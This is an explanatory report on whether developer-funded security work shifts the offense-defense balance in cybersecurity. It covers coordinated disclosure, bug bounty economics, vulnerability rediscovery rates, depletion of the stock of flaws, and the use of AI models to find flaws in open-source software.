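# Do developer-funded defensive security programs shift the balance between attackers and defenders?

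## What are these programs, and what would it mean to shift the balance?

In a developer-funded defensive security program, a company that makes software or artificial intelligence (AI) models pays to find and fix security flaws before attackers use them. The money may go to the company's own staff, to outsiders who report flaws, or to volunteers who maintain free software. Since 2025, a growing share has gone to using AI models to check other people's code.

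A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to break its security, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses one. Developer-funded defensive programs find vulnerabilities, lately in great numbers, but people dispute what follows from that. When a company announces that it has found a thousand flaws, the public learns a lot about its searching but little about attacks.

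### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Suppose a small open-source library, code that anyone may read and reuse, opens image files for browsers, phones and the software a hospital uses to view scans. Years ago, a programmer forgot to make it check the size that an image file declares. A doctored image can therefore overrun the memory set aside for it and let an attacker take control of the machine. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of such a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

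On March 2, 2027, an AI model reviewing the library's code flags the missing check. This is a candidate, a possible vulnerability that nobody has verified yet. The next day, a researcher at the company running the model writes privately to the library's maintainer, the person responsible for the project, here an unpaid volunteer with a day job. Telling the maintainer first, and the public only after a fix or a deadline, is called coordinated disclosure.

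The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. This can be most of the work, and the maintainer has to do it if the finder does not. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Dividing 99 by those thousands does not give the model's accuracy. A better guide is precision, the share of checked reports that turn out to be real flaws. Security companies sometimes call this the true positive rate, but in statistics that term means the share of all real flaws that a search catches.

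The common deadline has been 90 days, which would give the volunteer until June 1. For reports it makes from January 1, 2027, the AI company Anthropic aims to publish details of the more serious flaws after 30 days, or sooner if a patch comes out, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days. On those terms the volunteer would have until April 2, or April 16 with the extension. Short deadlines are hard on volunteers, but during long ones attackers may find the flaw independently, as CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) notes. The US cybersecurity agency wrote that guide with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

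The volunteer finishes a patch on April 10 and releases a new version on April 14. Until then, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists. After the release, it is patched upstream, meaning in the project's own code, and gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Some developers fix flaws without announcing them. CISA and its partners advise against these silent fixes because users are much less likely to install an update if nobody tells them what it repairs.

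On April 14 the hospital is as exposed as the day before, and arguably more so, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the check was missing. The browser makers ship the fix in May. The company that sells the scan viewer tests the new version over the summer, and the hospital installs it in November. If attackers break in through a doctored image in August, the flaw has been exploited in the wild, meaning in a real attack, four months after its patch. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details so that users have time to update, but this hospital took seven months.

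### Who pays, and whose software gets fixed

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Google has run one since 2010 and paid out a record of more than $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Outsiders who find nothing usually earn nothing, however long they search. The company's engineers triage the reports and write the fixes. Most of the benefit goes to the company's customers, and through them to the company.

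Many manufacturers have salaried in-house researchers who look for flaws before a product ships. CISA warns in its guide that internal efforts alone may miss some flaws, and gives this as a reason to invite outside researchers. A few companies also have their researchers examine software the companies do not own. The best-known example is Google's Project Zero, which Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* lists among the efforts that help widely used open-source code. Google pays for the search for flaws in that software, but someone else has to fix them.

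Grants pay for the upkeep of shared software. Quintin (2026) argued for them in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, after a large share of websites went down in October 2026. Quintin's example was PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites and depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. Quintin wanted corporations to contribute both money and people. Poireault (2026) reported in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that industry coalitions had by then formed around the same problem. AI companies often give credits, meaning free use of their models, in place of cash or alongside it. Credits can help a maintainer find a flaw or draft a patch, but they don't provide an income.

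In the newest programs, AI labs search other people's software for security flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026, and OpenAI launched Patch the Planet that June (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). The lab supplies the model, the computing power and usually some human checking. Anthropic generally has a human researcher confirm each finding before reporting it, but its OSS Scanner sends unreviewed, model-written reports to projects that have asked for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The software's users benefit if the fixes reach them, and the lab benefits because it sells the model that found the flaws.

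In one case, an AI lab's model helped find a flaw, and others did most of the work that followed. *Patch the Planet*, an OpenAI company post from October 2026, describes two months of work on critical vulnerabilities in PHP. The security firm Calif found a critical flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Wiz, another security company, found the same flaw independently, and much of the theory depends on this kind of rediscovery. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, and Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the details came out.

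A developer has more control and a stronger incentive when it secures its own product than when it secures shared software. Google decides when to fix its Chrome browser and can push the update to users' machines. It also suffers if customers lose trust. Whoever finds a flaw in the image library controls neither the fix nor its installation. Every company that uses the library benefits from the fix, including competitors, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. This is the usual problem with public goods, and it makes outside money for shared software more likely to fund work that would not have happened otherwise. It is also harder for the donor to ensure that flaws are fixed and the fixes installed.

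### What the balance is

Scholars of war use the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. In cybersecurity, the term has several meanings. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, finds it framed in terms of money spent, damage done, power to coerce, and inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask which way the balance is moving than who is ahead.

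To test even that, one needs a quantity that can move. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, supply one. They treat the expected success of an attack as a function of what the attacker and the defender each invest, fix a level of success, and ask for the smallest investment with which the attacker could expect to reach it. The balance is then the ratio of the two investments. They put the defender's spending on top. With the attacker's on top, a higher number means that defense is doing better:

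balance = (least that attackers must spend to cause a given amount of harm) ÷ (what defenders spend to prevent it)

Suppose that ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, does $1 billion of harm a year to American hospitals. Defenders spend $100 million, and attackers would need $50 million to do that much damage. These figures and the ones below are invented. The balance is the attackers' figure divided by the defenders', or 0.5. A new program now adds $10 million to the defense. If attackers then need $80 million to do the same damage, the balance rises to about 0.73 and the program has shifted it. If they need $55 million, attacks have become more expensive but the balance is still 0.5. If they need $52 million, attacks are still more expensive than before, but the balance has fallen to about 0.47, in the attackers' favor.

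Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that a balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so a program might shift it for criminals attacking hospitals but not for intelligence agencies attacking ministries. The ratio of offensive to defensive costs can also change with the scale of spending. If $3 million of offense just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million may not be what it takes to overcome $2 million. Attackers also consider what they stand to gain, and will spend more on a more valuable target. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any measurement must count the value of an operation as well as its cost to both sides.

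Lohn observes that the defender and the target are often different parties, which raises the question of whose spending belongs in the bottom half. For the image library, the AI lab pays for the search, but the volunteer's time and the hospital's testing are also defensive spending. A program that produces reports cheaply and leaves thousands of organizations to deal with them may cost the defense far more than its announced funding.

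### From money spent to harm averted

A company's money reduces harm through a series of steps. It pays for finding flaws, maintainers fix the flaws, users install the fixes, and the fixes prevent attacks that would have done harm. Only a fraction of the flaws makes it through each step, and the fractions multiply. For example, a program might find 1,000 real flaws, of which maintainers fix 400 and users install the fix in time for 200. Attackers would otherwise have used 4 of those 200, and in 2 of the 4 cases they get in some other way, perhaps with a stolen password. The program has then prevented the attacks that would have come through two flaws. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much harm those attacks would have done.

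These numbers are also made up, and a real program could do much better or worse. But they show why finding more flaws need not have a larger effect in the end. Twice the searching may yield 2,000 flaws, but if the same volunteers must repair them, the number fixed may stay at 400, or fall because triage takes time they used to spend on patches.

Installation is a weak point because it depends on people whom the program does not pay. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives the name "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) to

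 companies that rely heavily on old software, staff their security poorly and struggle to keep up with good practice. Even careful organizations have reasons to wait, since an untested update can stop a business as surely as an attack can. Attackers are free to go after whoever is slowest. So a fix that reaches half of all machines may prevent much less than half of the harm.

Blocking one method of attack does less to reduce attacks when attackers can switch to another. Golden Gate Institute argues that when AI automates one step of an attack, the number of attacks may hardly change, because that step was already easy or because another step now limits attackers. The same reasoning applies to defense. Closing off a route that attackers seldom needed will not slow them much, but closing one they have no good way to replace might slow them a great deal.

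The later links are also much harder to observe. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) assembled public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The records gave a disclosure date for 98% of them but dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. The rest may have been patched, but no usable record gave a date. Installation dates were missing altogether because organizations do not publish them. Outsiders can therefore count discovered flaws with some confidence and fixes with less, but they must mostly guess at what happens afterward.

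There is some evidence that the early links can improve while the late ones get worse. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, sorted industry statistics into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The vulnerability measures improved. In one testing company's scans, the share of applications with none of ten notorious kinds of web flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025, and another company found that the median time to resolve serious flaws had fallen from 112 days to 37. The consequence measures mostly worsened. Companies reported 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and the median loss per incident was about 15 times higher. The largest firms had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses had become twice as likely. This is roughly what one would expect if better software mainly reached those who could afford to keep it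 up to date.

This does not show that the defensive work failed. Far more of the economy was online by 2025, and losses might have been worse without it. Trend lines do not show a program's counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that a rise in observed attacks may reflect better detection. Google saw attackers use 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. Healey and Jain say this could mean that attackers were thriving, or that defenders were patching so quickly that older flaws no longer worked.

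### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The modest claim is that a program does some good. This is true if even one attack failed, or did less damage, because of a fix that would otherwise have come later or not at all, so a single well-documented case could establish it. Flaws found, and even flaws patched upstream, are only indirect evidence, but the claim is plausible for a large program.

A stronger claim is that a program is worth the resources it uses. Supporting that claim requires estimating the harm averted and comparing it with all of those resources, including the time of maintainers and of the people who install updates. It also requires comparing the program with other uses of the money. For example, ten million dollars spent on finding flaws might have done more good if it had paid hospitals to install existing patches.

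The claim that a program shifts the balance is stronger in another way, because it concerns attackers as well as defenders. The evidence has to show that attackers must now spend more per dollar of defense to cause the same harm than they would have without the program. Healey and Jain add that the advantage must last. An advantage that lasts only a month, while criminals look for a new way in, would not count for much.

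A program can be worth its cost without shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. If $10 million of patches averts $50 million of losses, the money was well spent, even if attackers can regain their advantage for a few thousand dollars by switching to another flaw. A worsening balance also does not prove that a program had no effect, since attackers' tools may have improved that year by more than the program could offset. Measurement has so far lagged well behind spending, but *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the net advantage from AI tools is not fixed in advance and that people can both measure and shape it.

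## When does fixing a flaw prevent an attack?

A fix prevents an attack if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw, and if the victim installs the patch first. Fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents nothing. It may even do harm, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch while many users have yet to install it. The hospital that has yet to patch its faulty image library might have been safer if nobody had examined the library's code.

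### The argument for not looking

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) compares two histories of the same flaw. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw and the vendor publishes a patch. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and attack people who have not yet installed the patch, doing harm C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret, doing harm C_priv, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a patch and the same public attacks follow, so the total harm is C_priv + C_pub.

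A researcher who has just found a flaw can report it, and C_pub follows. The researcher can also keep quiet and hope that nobody else finds it. If p is the probability that an attacker does, silence costs p × (C_priv + C_pub) on average. Reporting therefore reduces harm only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, p must be above one half, and if they would do half as much, above two thirds. Rescorla deliberately made the model favor reporting by assuming that every second finder is an attacker. An honest second finder would only lead to the same publication later.

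To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in no particular order. The chance that anyone rediscovers a given flaw during a program's life is then no higher than the share of the program's flaws that people find in that time. Nobody can measure that share directly, because nobody can count the flaws that remain, but if searchers are using up a limited stock, discoveries should become rarer as the program ages.

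Rescorla looked for such a decline in ICAT, a public US index of known flaws, and found no reliable sign of one in four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). Rescorla then dated 1,391 flaws by the release that introduced them and compared the groups from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws exaggerates any decline, since young programs cannot contain old flaws, and even the pooled data implied that searchers needed about 2.5 years to find half the flaws. The data were also consistent with no depletion, in which case p would be close to zero and reporting would almost always do net harm.

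If every flaw is instead discovered eventually, silence still delays the harm, and most people prefer harm later to harm now. Economists express that preference as a discount rate. Rescorla calculated that the expected harm from staying silent was 89% of C_priv + C_pub at a rate of 3% a year, and 66% at 12%. Reporting would be worthwhile only if a flaw that attackers found first did at least 12% more harm than one that researchers found first, or 52% more at the higher rate. Rescorla doubted that the difference reached even 10%, because victims would soon notice the secret attacks. One estimate at the time was that flaws stayed secret for about a month.

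That month now looks far too short. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US standards agency NIST and two universities, cites a measurement in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. This makes C_priv larger than Rescorla assumed, though attackers who want to keep a flaw secret may use it on only a few targets.

Rescorla complained that an enormous effort to find flaws had left so little trace in the data, but did not claim to have proved that finding them is useless. The paper recommended moving some of that effort into responding to known flaws and into automatic patching, which makes C_pub smaller. It made exceptions for reporting flaws that attackers are already using, which brings an immediate benefit, and for research into new kinds of flaw, which may be worthwhile even if finding another example of an old kind is not.

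### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* challenged the idea that p is negligible. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with one discovery. Ozment checked whether they had worked independently by reading their published reports and corresponding with them. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had been found independently by at least two people. Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days to patch those 14. Anyone who found a flaw after its patch came out had no reason to report it, so the count leaves out later rediscoveries.

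Ozment also explained why the order of discovery is far from random. People use the same tools, and when someone describes a new kind of mistake, others look for more examples. Attention also follows fashions. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries. Rescorla had allowed for something like this, suggesting that several people might find the more obvious flaws while a large remainder stayed undiscovered. If so, the average p for all flaws is the wrong number to use for the flaws people actually find.

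Two studies from 2017 used larger samples. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined just over 200 zero-day exploits from a private group, spanning 2002 to 2016, and checked whether outsiders had since found and disclosed the same flaws. Outsiders disclosed 5.76% of the stock in the median year (usually quoted as 5.7%), 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over all 14 years. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, the estimated average life before public disclosure was 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

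The yearly disclosure rate of 5.7% and the average life of 6.9 years are less consistent than they seem. Ablon and Bogart's model assumes a constant risk of disclosure, so an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5% of flaws are disclosed each year, more than twice 5.7%. The lower figure is a median of yearly percentages for the stock, while the average life comes from fitting the model to the 127 dated exploits. Anyone who uses "the RAND figure" in a calculation therefore has to choose between two very different rates.

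Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports in the records of four open-source projects. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report from a different finder. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Google's Android and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL. These figures revise the paper's first version, which gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because Google's automatic testing system had generated many of Chrome's duplicates by itself.

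These rates cover the time between a first report and the public fix, so a project that patches within a week collects few duplicates. Poor records can also hide duplicates. In 2014, two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but the project's records credit only one of them.

Slow patching can explain at most part of the gap between the two studies. Three months after the first report, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a duplicate, against 0.87% after 90 days in the RAND study. The samples also differ. Herr and colleagues counted a duplicate whenever any two parties reported the same serious flaw. Ablon and Bogart checked whether the public had found flaws held by one skilled group, which may have searched in unusual places and by unusual methods. That group's stock also included old flaws that outsiders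 had missed for years, while each browser or Android flaw was tracked from the day it was first reported. Newly reported flaws are probably easier to find than flaws that have gone unnoticed for years.

Neither study observed attackers finding flaws. If an attacker discovered one of the private group's flaws and kept it secret, RAND's data would not include that discovery, and criminals do not report the flaws they find to Google. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence from outside these sources. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That would be a rate of 20%, but, as they warn, five flaws are far too few to generalize from. The published rates therefore measure how often researchers duplicate each other's work, or that of one private group,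 and the rate for criminals or spies could be higher or lower.

### Illustration: one flaw over five years

Even a low yearly rate of rediscovery adds up if the flaw stays in use for long. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is q each year, the chance that nobody finds it in L years is (1−q)^L, so the chance that somebody does is 1−(1−q)^L. Over five years, that is about 25% when q is 5.7% and 83% when q is 30%.

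The net benefit of fixing a flaw is the harm the fix is expected to prevent, minus the harm from publishing the flaw. In an invented example, suppose that publication does $1 million of harm to people who patch late, and that secret attacks would do $2 million of harm before anyone noticed. Suppose also, for now, that anyone who finds the flaw second is an attacker, as in Rescorla's model. If an attacker finds the flaw first, the secret attacks and later publication together do $3 million of harm. The net benefit of the fix is therefore $3 million multiplied by the chance of rediscovery, minus the $1 million from publication. With automatic updates, suppose that publication does only $200,000 of harm.

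| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance within five years | Net benefit with slow patching | Net benefit with automatic updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | −$0.24 million | +$0.36 million |
| 13.5% | 52% | +$0.55 million | +$0.93 million |
| 30% | 83% | +$1.50 million | +$1.63 million |

With slow patching, the fix was a good idea on one reading of the RAND data and a bad idea on the other. With automatic updates, fixing is a good idea at all three rates. In this example, installing patches faster does more good than any plausible refinement of the estimate of q.

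If half of the second finders are honest, the benefit with slow patching falls to about $0.66 million at the 30% rate and almost disappears at 13.5%. The formula also spreads the risk evenly over the years, but more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues observed in the Chrome and Android records came within a month of the first report. A maintainer who takes a year to fix a flaw may therefore leave users exposed when the risk is highest.

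### Does the stock run down?

A defensive program might also protect people by removing so many flaws that attackers struggle to find another. Rescorla found little sign of this, but the ICAT database he used was a poor source for dating flaws because its entries often listed only recent versions of the affected software, even when the flaw was much older.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), traced each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They chose OpenBSD because if even it showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably would not either. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had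 been found by the end.

This is decent evidence that a careful project can reduce a fixed stock of flaws, but the process was slow. Half of the old flaws reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so reports could have fallen because flaw hunters lost interest in OpenBSD's older code. The other 53 flaws arrived with later versions, so programmers were adding new flaws while people fixed the old ones.

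Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws from Firefox. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with age, although today's programmers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. So the supply of flaws can be depleted, at least in well-maintained software, but only if people keep removing flaws faster than they add them.

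### Illustration: 100 flaws out of how many?

The number of flaws a program reports fixing doesn't measure how much the program slows attackers, because that also depends on how many flaws the software had. Suppose a program removes 100 flaws, and an attacker searches at random for one that works. If the software began with 10,000 flaws, 9,900 remain and the search takes about 1% longer. If it began with 200, 100 remain and the search takes twice as long.

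Even removing 100 of the 200 flaws may not stop an attacker who already holds several. If the attacker holds three, drawn at random from the 200, the chance that the program removed all three is only 12%. If there were 10,000 flaws and the program still removed 100, the chance would be about one in a million. Ablon and Bogart suggest that an attacking organization may need only a few spare flaws. New code can also undo the gain. If programmers add 50 flaws a year, a stock that fell from 200 to 100 is back at 200 after two years.

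A large stock of flaws weakens both arguments for fixing them. When flaws are plentiful and people find them at random, an attacker is unlikely to find the particular one that a defender removed, and has many others to choose from. In a small stock, rediscovery is likely and each removal leaves attackers with noticeably fewer options. But Ozment's point about shared tools and fashions implies that one should count the flaws attackers can reach, rather than the whole stock. Of 10,000 flaws, perhaps only 200 are within reach of a given group of attackers, given their skill and budget. Removing 100 of those 200 could slow these attackers considerably, even though 9,900 flaws remain, while removing 100 flaws beyond their reach would hardly affect them.

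In their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart found little overlap between the flaws that different groups discover. They say this could mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are plentiful, disclosing one protects users only modestly, because another usually exists. If they are hard to find, few attackers would have found the disclosed flaw anyway, but those who depend on such flaws may have no easy replacement.

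### What AI does to the two numbers

AI could raise the chance of rediscovery, because many searchers now use a few similar models. For example, Calif and Wiz independently found the same critical PHP flaw in 2026. Experiments give a better idea of how often this might happen.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, inexpensive models could find 95 publicly listed flaws in eight open-source projects. An AI system built by the researchers' employer, the security company AISLE, had already found these flaws. The best model found 65 of the 95 over four attempts, and the ten models together found 84 in runs that began with a short briefing on the code. Twelve attempts divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, which an attacker could afford.

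However, the researchers told the models which files to examine, between one and seven for each flaw, while a real attacker would have to search the whole project. The sample also included only flaws that an AI system had already found, so it left out those that such systems tend to miss. The best model's 68% is therefore not an estimate of q, but it does show that once one AI system has found a flaw, much cheaper ones can often recognize it when given the right files.

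Searchers with similar models still get different results. In the runs with briefings, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, the language of much basic internet software. Even a single model's results varied between attempts, and on average one attempt found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a company that sells code scanners, found more consistency for known flaws. Models found 158 flaws from Snyk's own reference list, 134 of them in all five identical runs. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared in all five, and about half appeared just once. The programs in that test were small. The two experiments suggest that models find the same easier flaws, while finding the harder ones depends more on luck, the choice of model and the number of attempts.

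Some flaws seem to have been out of reach for most searchers, at least for a while. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026. When told which file to examine, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a tiny sample, and the test covered only models from spring 2026. A flaw that only one restricted model can find in April may be within many attackers' reach by the next year, so a low rate of rediscovery at first does not mean the fix was pointless.

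Cheap searching also seems to be revealing a larger stock of flaws. Lbath and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 entries in the CVE catalogue and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old, in widely used code, became several times more frequent. Years of human review and automatic testing had missed these flaws. Some people in the industry expect the supply to run out once AI has swept the existing code, but Lbath and colleagues treat this as an open question. Discoveries would surge at the start of a successful cleanup, but also if the stock were practically unlimited. A fall in discoveries while people searched just as hard with equally good tools would distinguish the first case from the second.

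One of these effects makes fixing a flaw less useful, and the other makes it more useful. In the earlier illustration, 200 of 10,000 flaws were within attackers' reach. If new models bring 5,000 within reach, removing 100 still leaves attackers with 4,900 choices. But attackers with the same models are also more likely to find any given one of those 5,000 flaws, so leaving it alone becomes riskier. Rescorla's advice to keep quiet depended on a low chance of rediscovery, so it becomes harder to defend as searching gets easier. Exhausting the supply of flaws becomes more plausible only if maintainers can repair them on a similar scale.

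Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix, or from disclosure to attack. They also cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw, and another in which companies took more than six months to install a client software patch on 90% of their machines. More discoveries will therefore mean more published flaws, repaired as slowly as before. While repairs are this slow, searching for flaws does the most good in software that updates automatically. There, it can remove flaws that cheap models would soon have found, without giving attackers months to exploit the announcement.

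## Do bug bounties reduce harm?

Most bounties cover software that the paying company controls and can often update directly, so publishing a fix usually does little harm. But a bounty reduces harm only if the company's own staff would have missed the flaw or found it too late.

### What the money buys

A company that runs a bounty publishes a table of rewards and a list of products that outsiders may test. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne to run the program. HackerOne's programs paid out $81 million in one year, according to Security Informed.

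The most obvious benefit of a bug bounty is that outsiders may find flaws that staff miss. A bounty might also draw hackers away from crime by giving them a legal way to earn money from the same skills. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) mentions that, besides leading to fixes, a bounty signals to customers that the company cares about security. That signal helps the company, but users are safer only if the company acts on the reports. Companies can also misuse a bounty to buy silence, as Uber did in 2016 when it paid data thieves through its program.

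There is little evidence that bounties draw hackers away from attack. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that exploit brokers, who buy flaws and may resell them to people who want to use them, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do. But brokers want only a narrow selection of flaws, so bounties can compete for the rest, and for researchers who would never sell to a broker. Both Wang and colleagues and Atefi and colleagues provide evidence about finding flaws, but neither group observed anyone giving up attacks for bounties.

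### What happened when Google paid more

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive products, where an attack could have global impact, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least sensitive products stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google's research arm, used the company's internal records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

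The study counted 957 flaws from 487 researchers, including only confirmed vulnerabilities and removing duplicates so that worthless reports could not inflate the total. The monthly average rose by about 13 flaws, from roughly 37 to 50 (95% confidence interval for the increase 3.9 to 22.0). The elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid, was 0.206 (interval 0.088 to 0.451). Doubling the reward would therefore bring in about 20% more flaws.

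Raising rewards is an expensive way to get more flaws reported. Suppose a company pays $1,000 each for 100 flaws. If it doubles the reward and gets 120.6 flaws, its bill rises from $100,000 to $241,200, an increase of almost $6,900 per additional flaw. Most of that increase goes to people who would have reported their flaws at the original reward.

The result was very different for the most sensitive products, where reports rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month and the average payment rose from about $7,400 to $16,600. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional flaw cost Google around $17,600, which is cheap for a flaw that could affect people worldwide. The elasticity was 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The interval is wide because the monthly averages represent only six flaws before the change and 20 after it. If researchers had found eight flaws in the earlier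 period, the increase would have been 650% instead of 900%.

Researchers seem to have moved toward better-paid products more than toward more dangerous attacks. Google rates a product's sensitivity separately from a flaw's severity. The number of high- or critical-severity flaws rose, with an elasticity of only 0.26, but their share of the total did not clearly change. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good increased from 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

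To check whether the money caused these changes, Wang and colleagues also looked for a sudden jump in July 2024, beyond any existing trend. Their estimate for all flaws was again about 13 a month, but the interval included zero. The jump was clearer for the most sensitive products, at about two a month. A sudden jump is a demanding test because researchers may need months to find a flaw after they start looking.

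They also examined two Google programs whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software. Reports there rose only from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, which could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that interest in finding flaws was growing across all of Google's programs. But the comparison is imperfect because the average payment in these two programs rose by 76% even though the posted rewards stayed the same. Some researchers may also have left them for the program that now paid more, which would exaggerate the difference.

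Google also launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards and fresh publicity, which complicates the findings. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud flaws, 500 flaws remained and the overall increase disappeared, but the increase for the most sensitive products persisted. A large grant in December may have drawn leading researchers away from non-Cloud products, so the lack of an overall increase doesn't prove that the rewards had no effect. Still, the evidence that higher rewards led researchers to find more flaws is much stronger for Google's most sensitive products than for its products overall.

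After the change, a small group of unusually productive new researchers joined Google's program, and experienced participants found more flaws in the most sensitive products. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the newcomers may have moved from other companies' bounty programs. If so, other companies lost some of what Google gained, and Google's figures overstate the public benefit.

Sridhar and Ng's *Hacking for Good* (2021) estimated a similar overall response to price outside Google, with an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for programs on HackerOne. A company's size and fame had little effect on how many valid reports it received, which is encouraging for small companies that cannot match Google's rewards. Programs received fewer valid reports as they aged, unless the company opened more of its products to testing. As with OpenBSD, researchers may have already found the easy flaws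 or merely lost interest.

### Would someone else have found the flaws?

Atefi and colleagues addressed harm more directly by studying who else finds the flaws that bounty hunters report. They collected 25,358 valid security reports from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, dating back to 2008, and 6,066 from Firefox, dating back to 2012. Like Herr and colleagues, they used duplicate reports to measure rediscovery, but they could also separate stable releases, which the public uses, from development releases, which mostly testers use.

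| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Flaws rediscovered at least once | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Average days to patch | 80.7 | 12.4 | 73.6 | 103.4 |

People rediscovered flaws in Chromium's stable releases twice as often as flaws in its development releases, but that doesn't necessarily mean the stable flaws were easier to find. They stayed open more than six times as long, and more than six times as many outsiders were reporting flaws in stable releases. Dividing each rate by the patching time gives a crude measure of speed, by which people rediscovered Chromium's development flaws about three times as fast as its stable ones. Firefox's two rates come out about equal, although fewer outsiders worked on the development releases.

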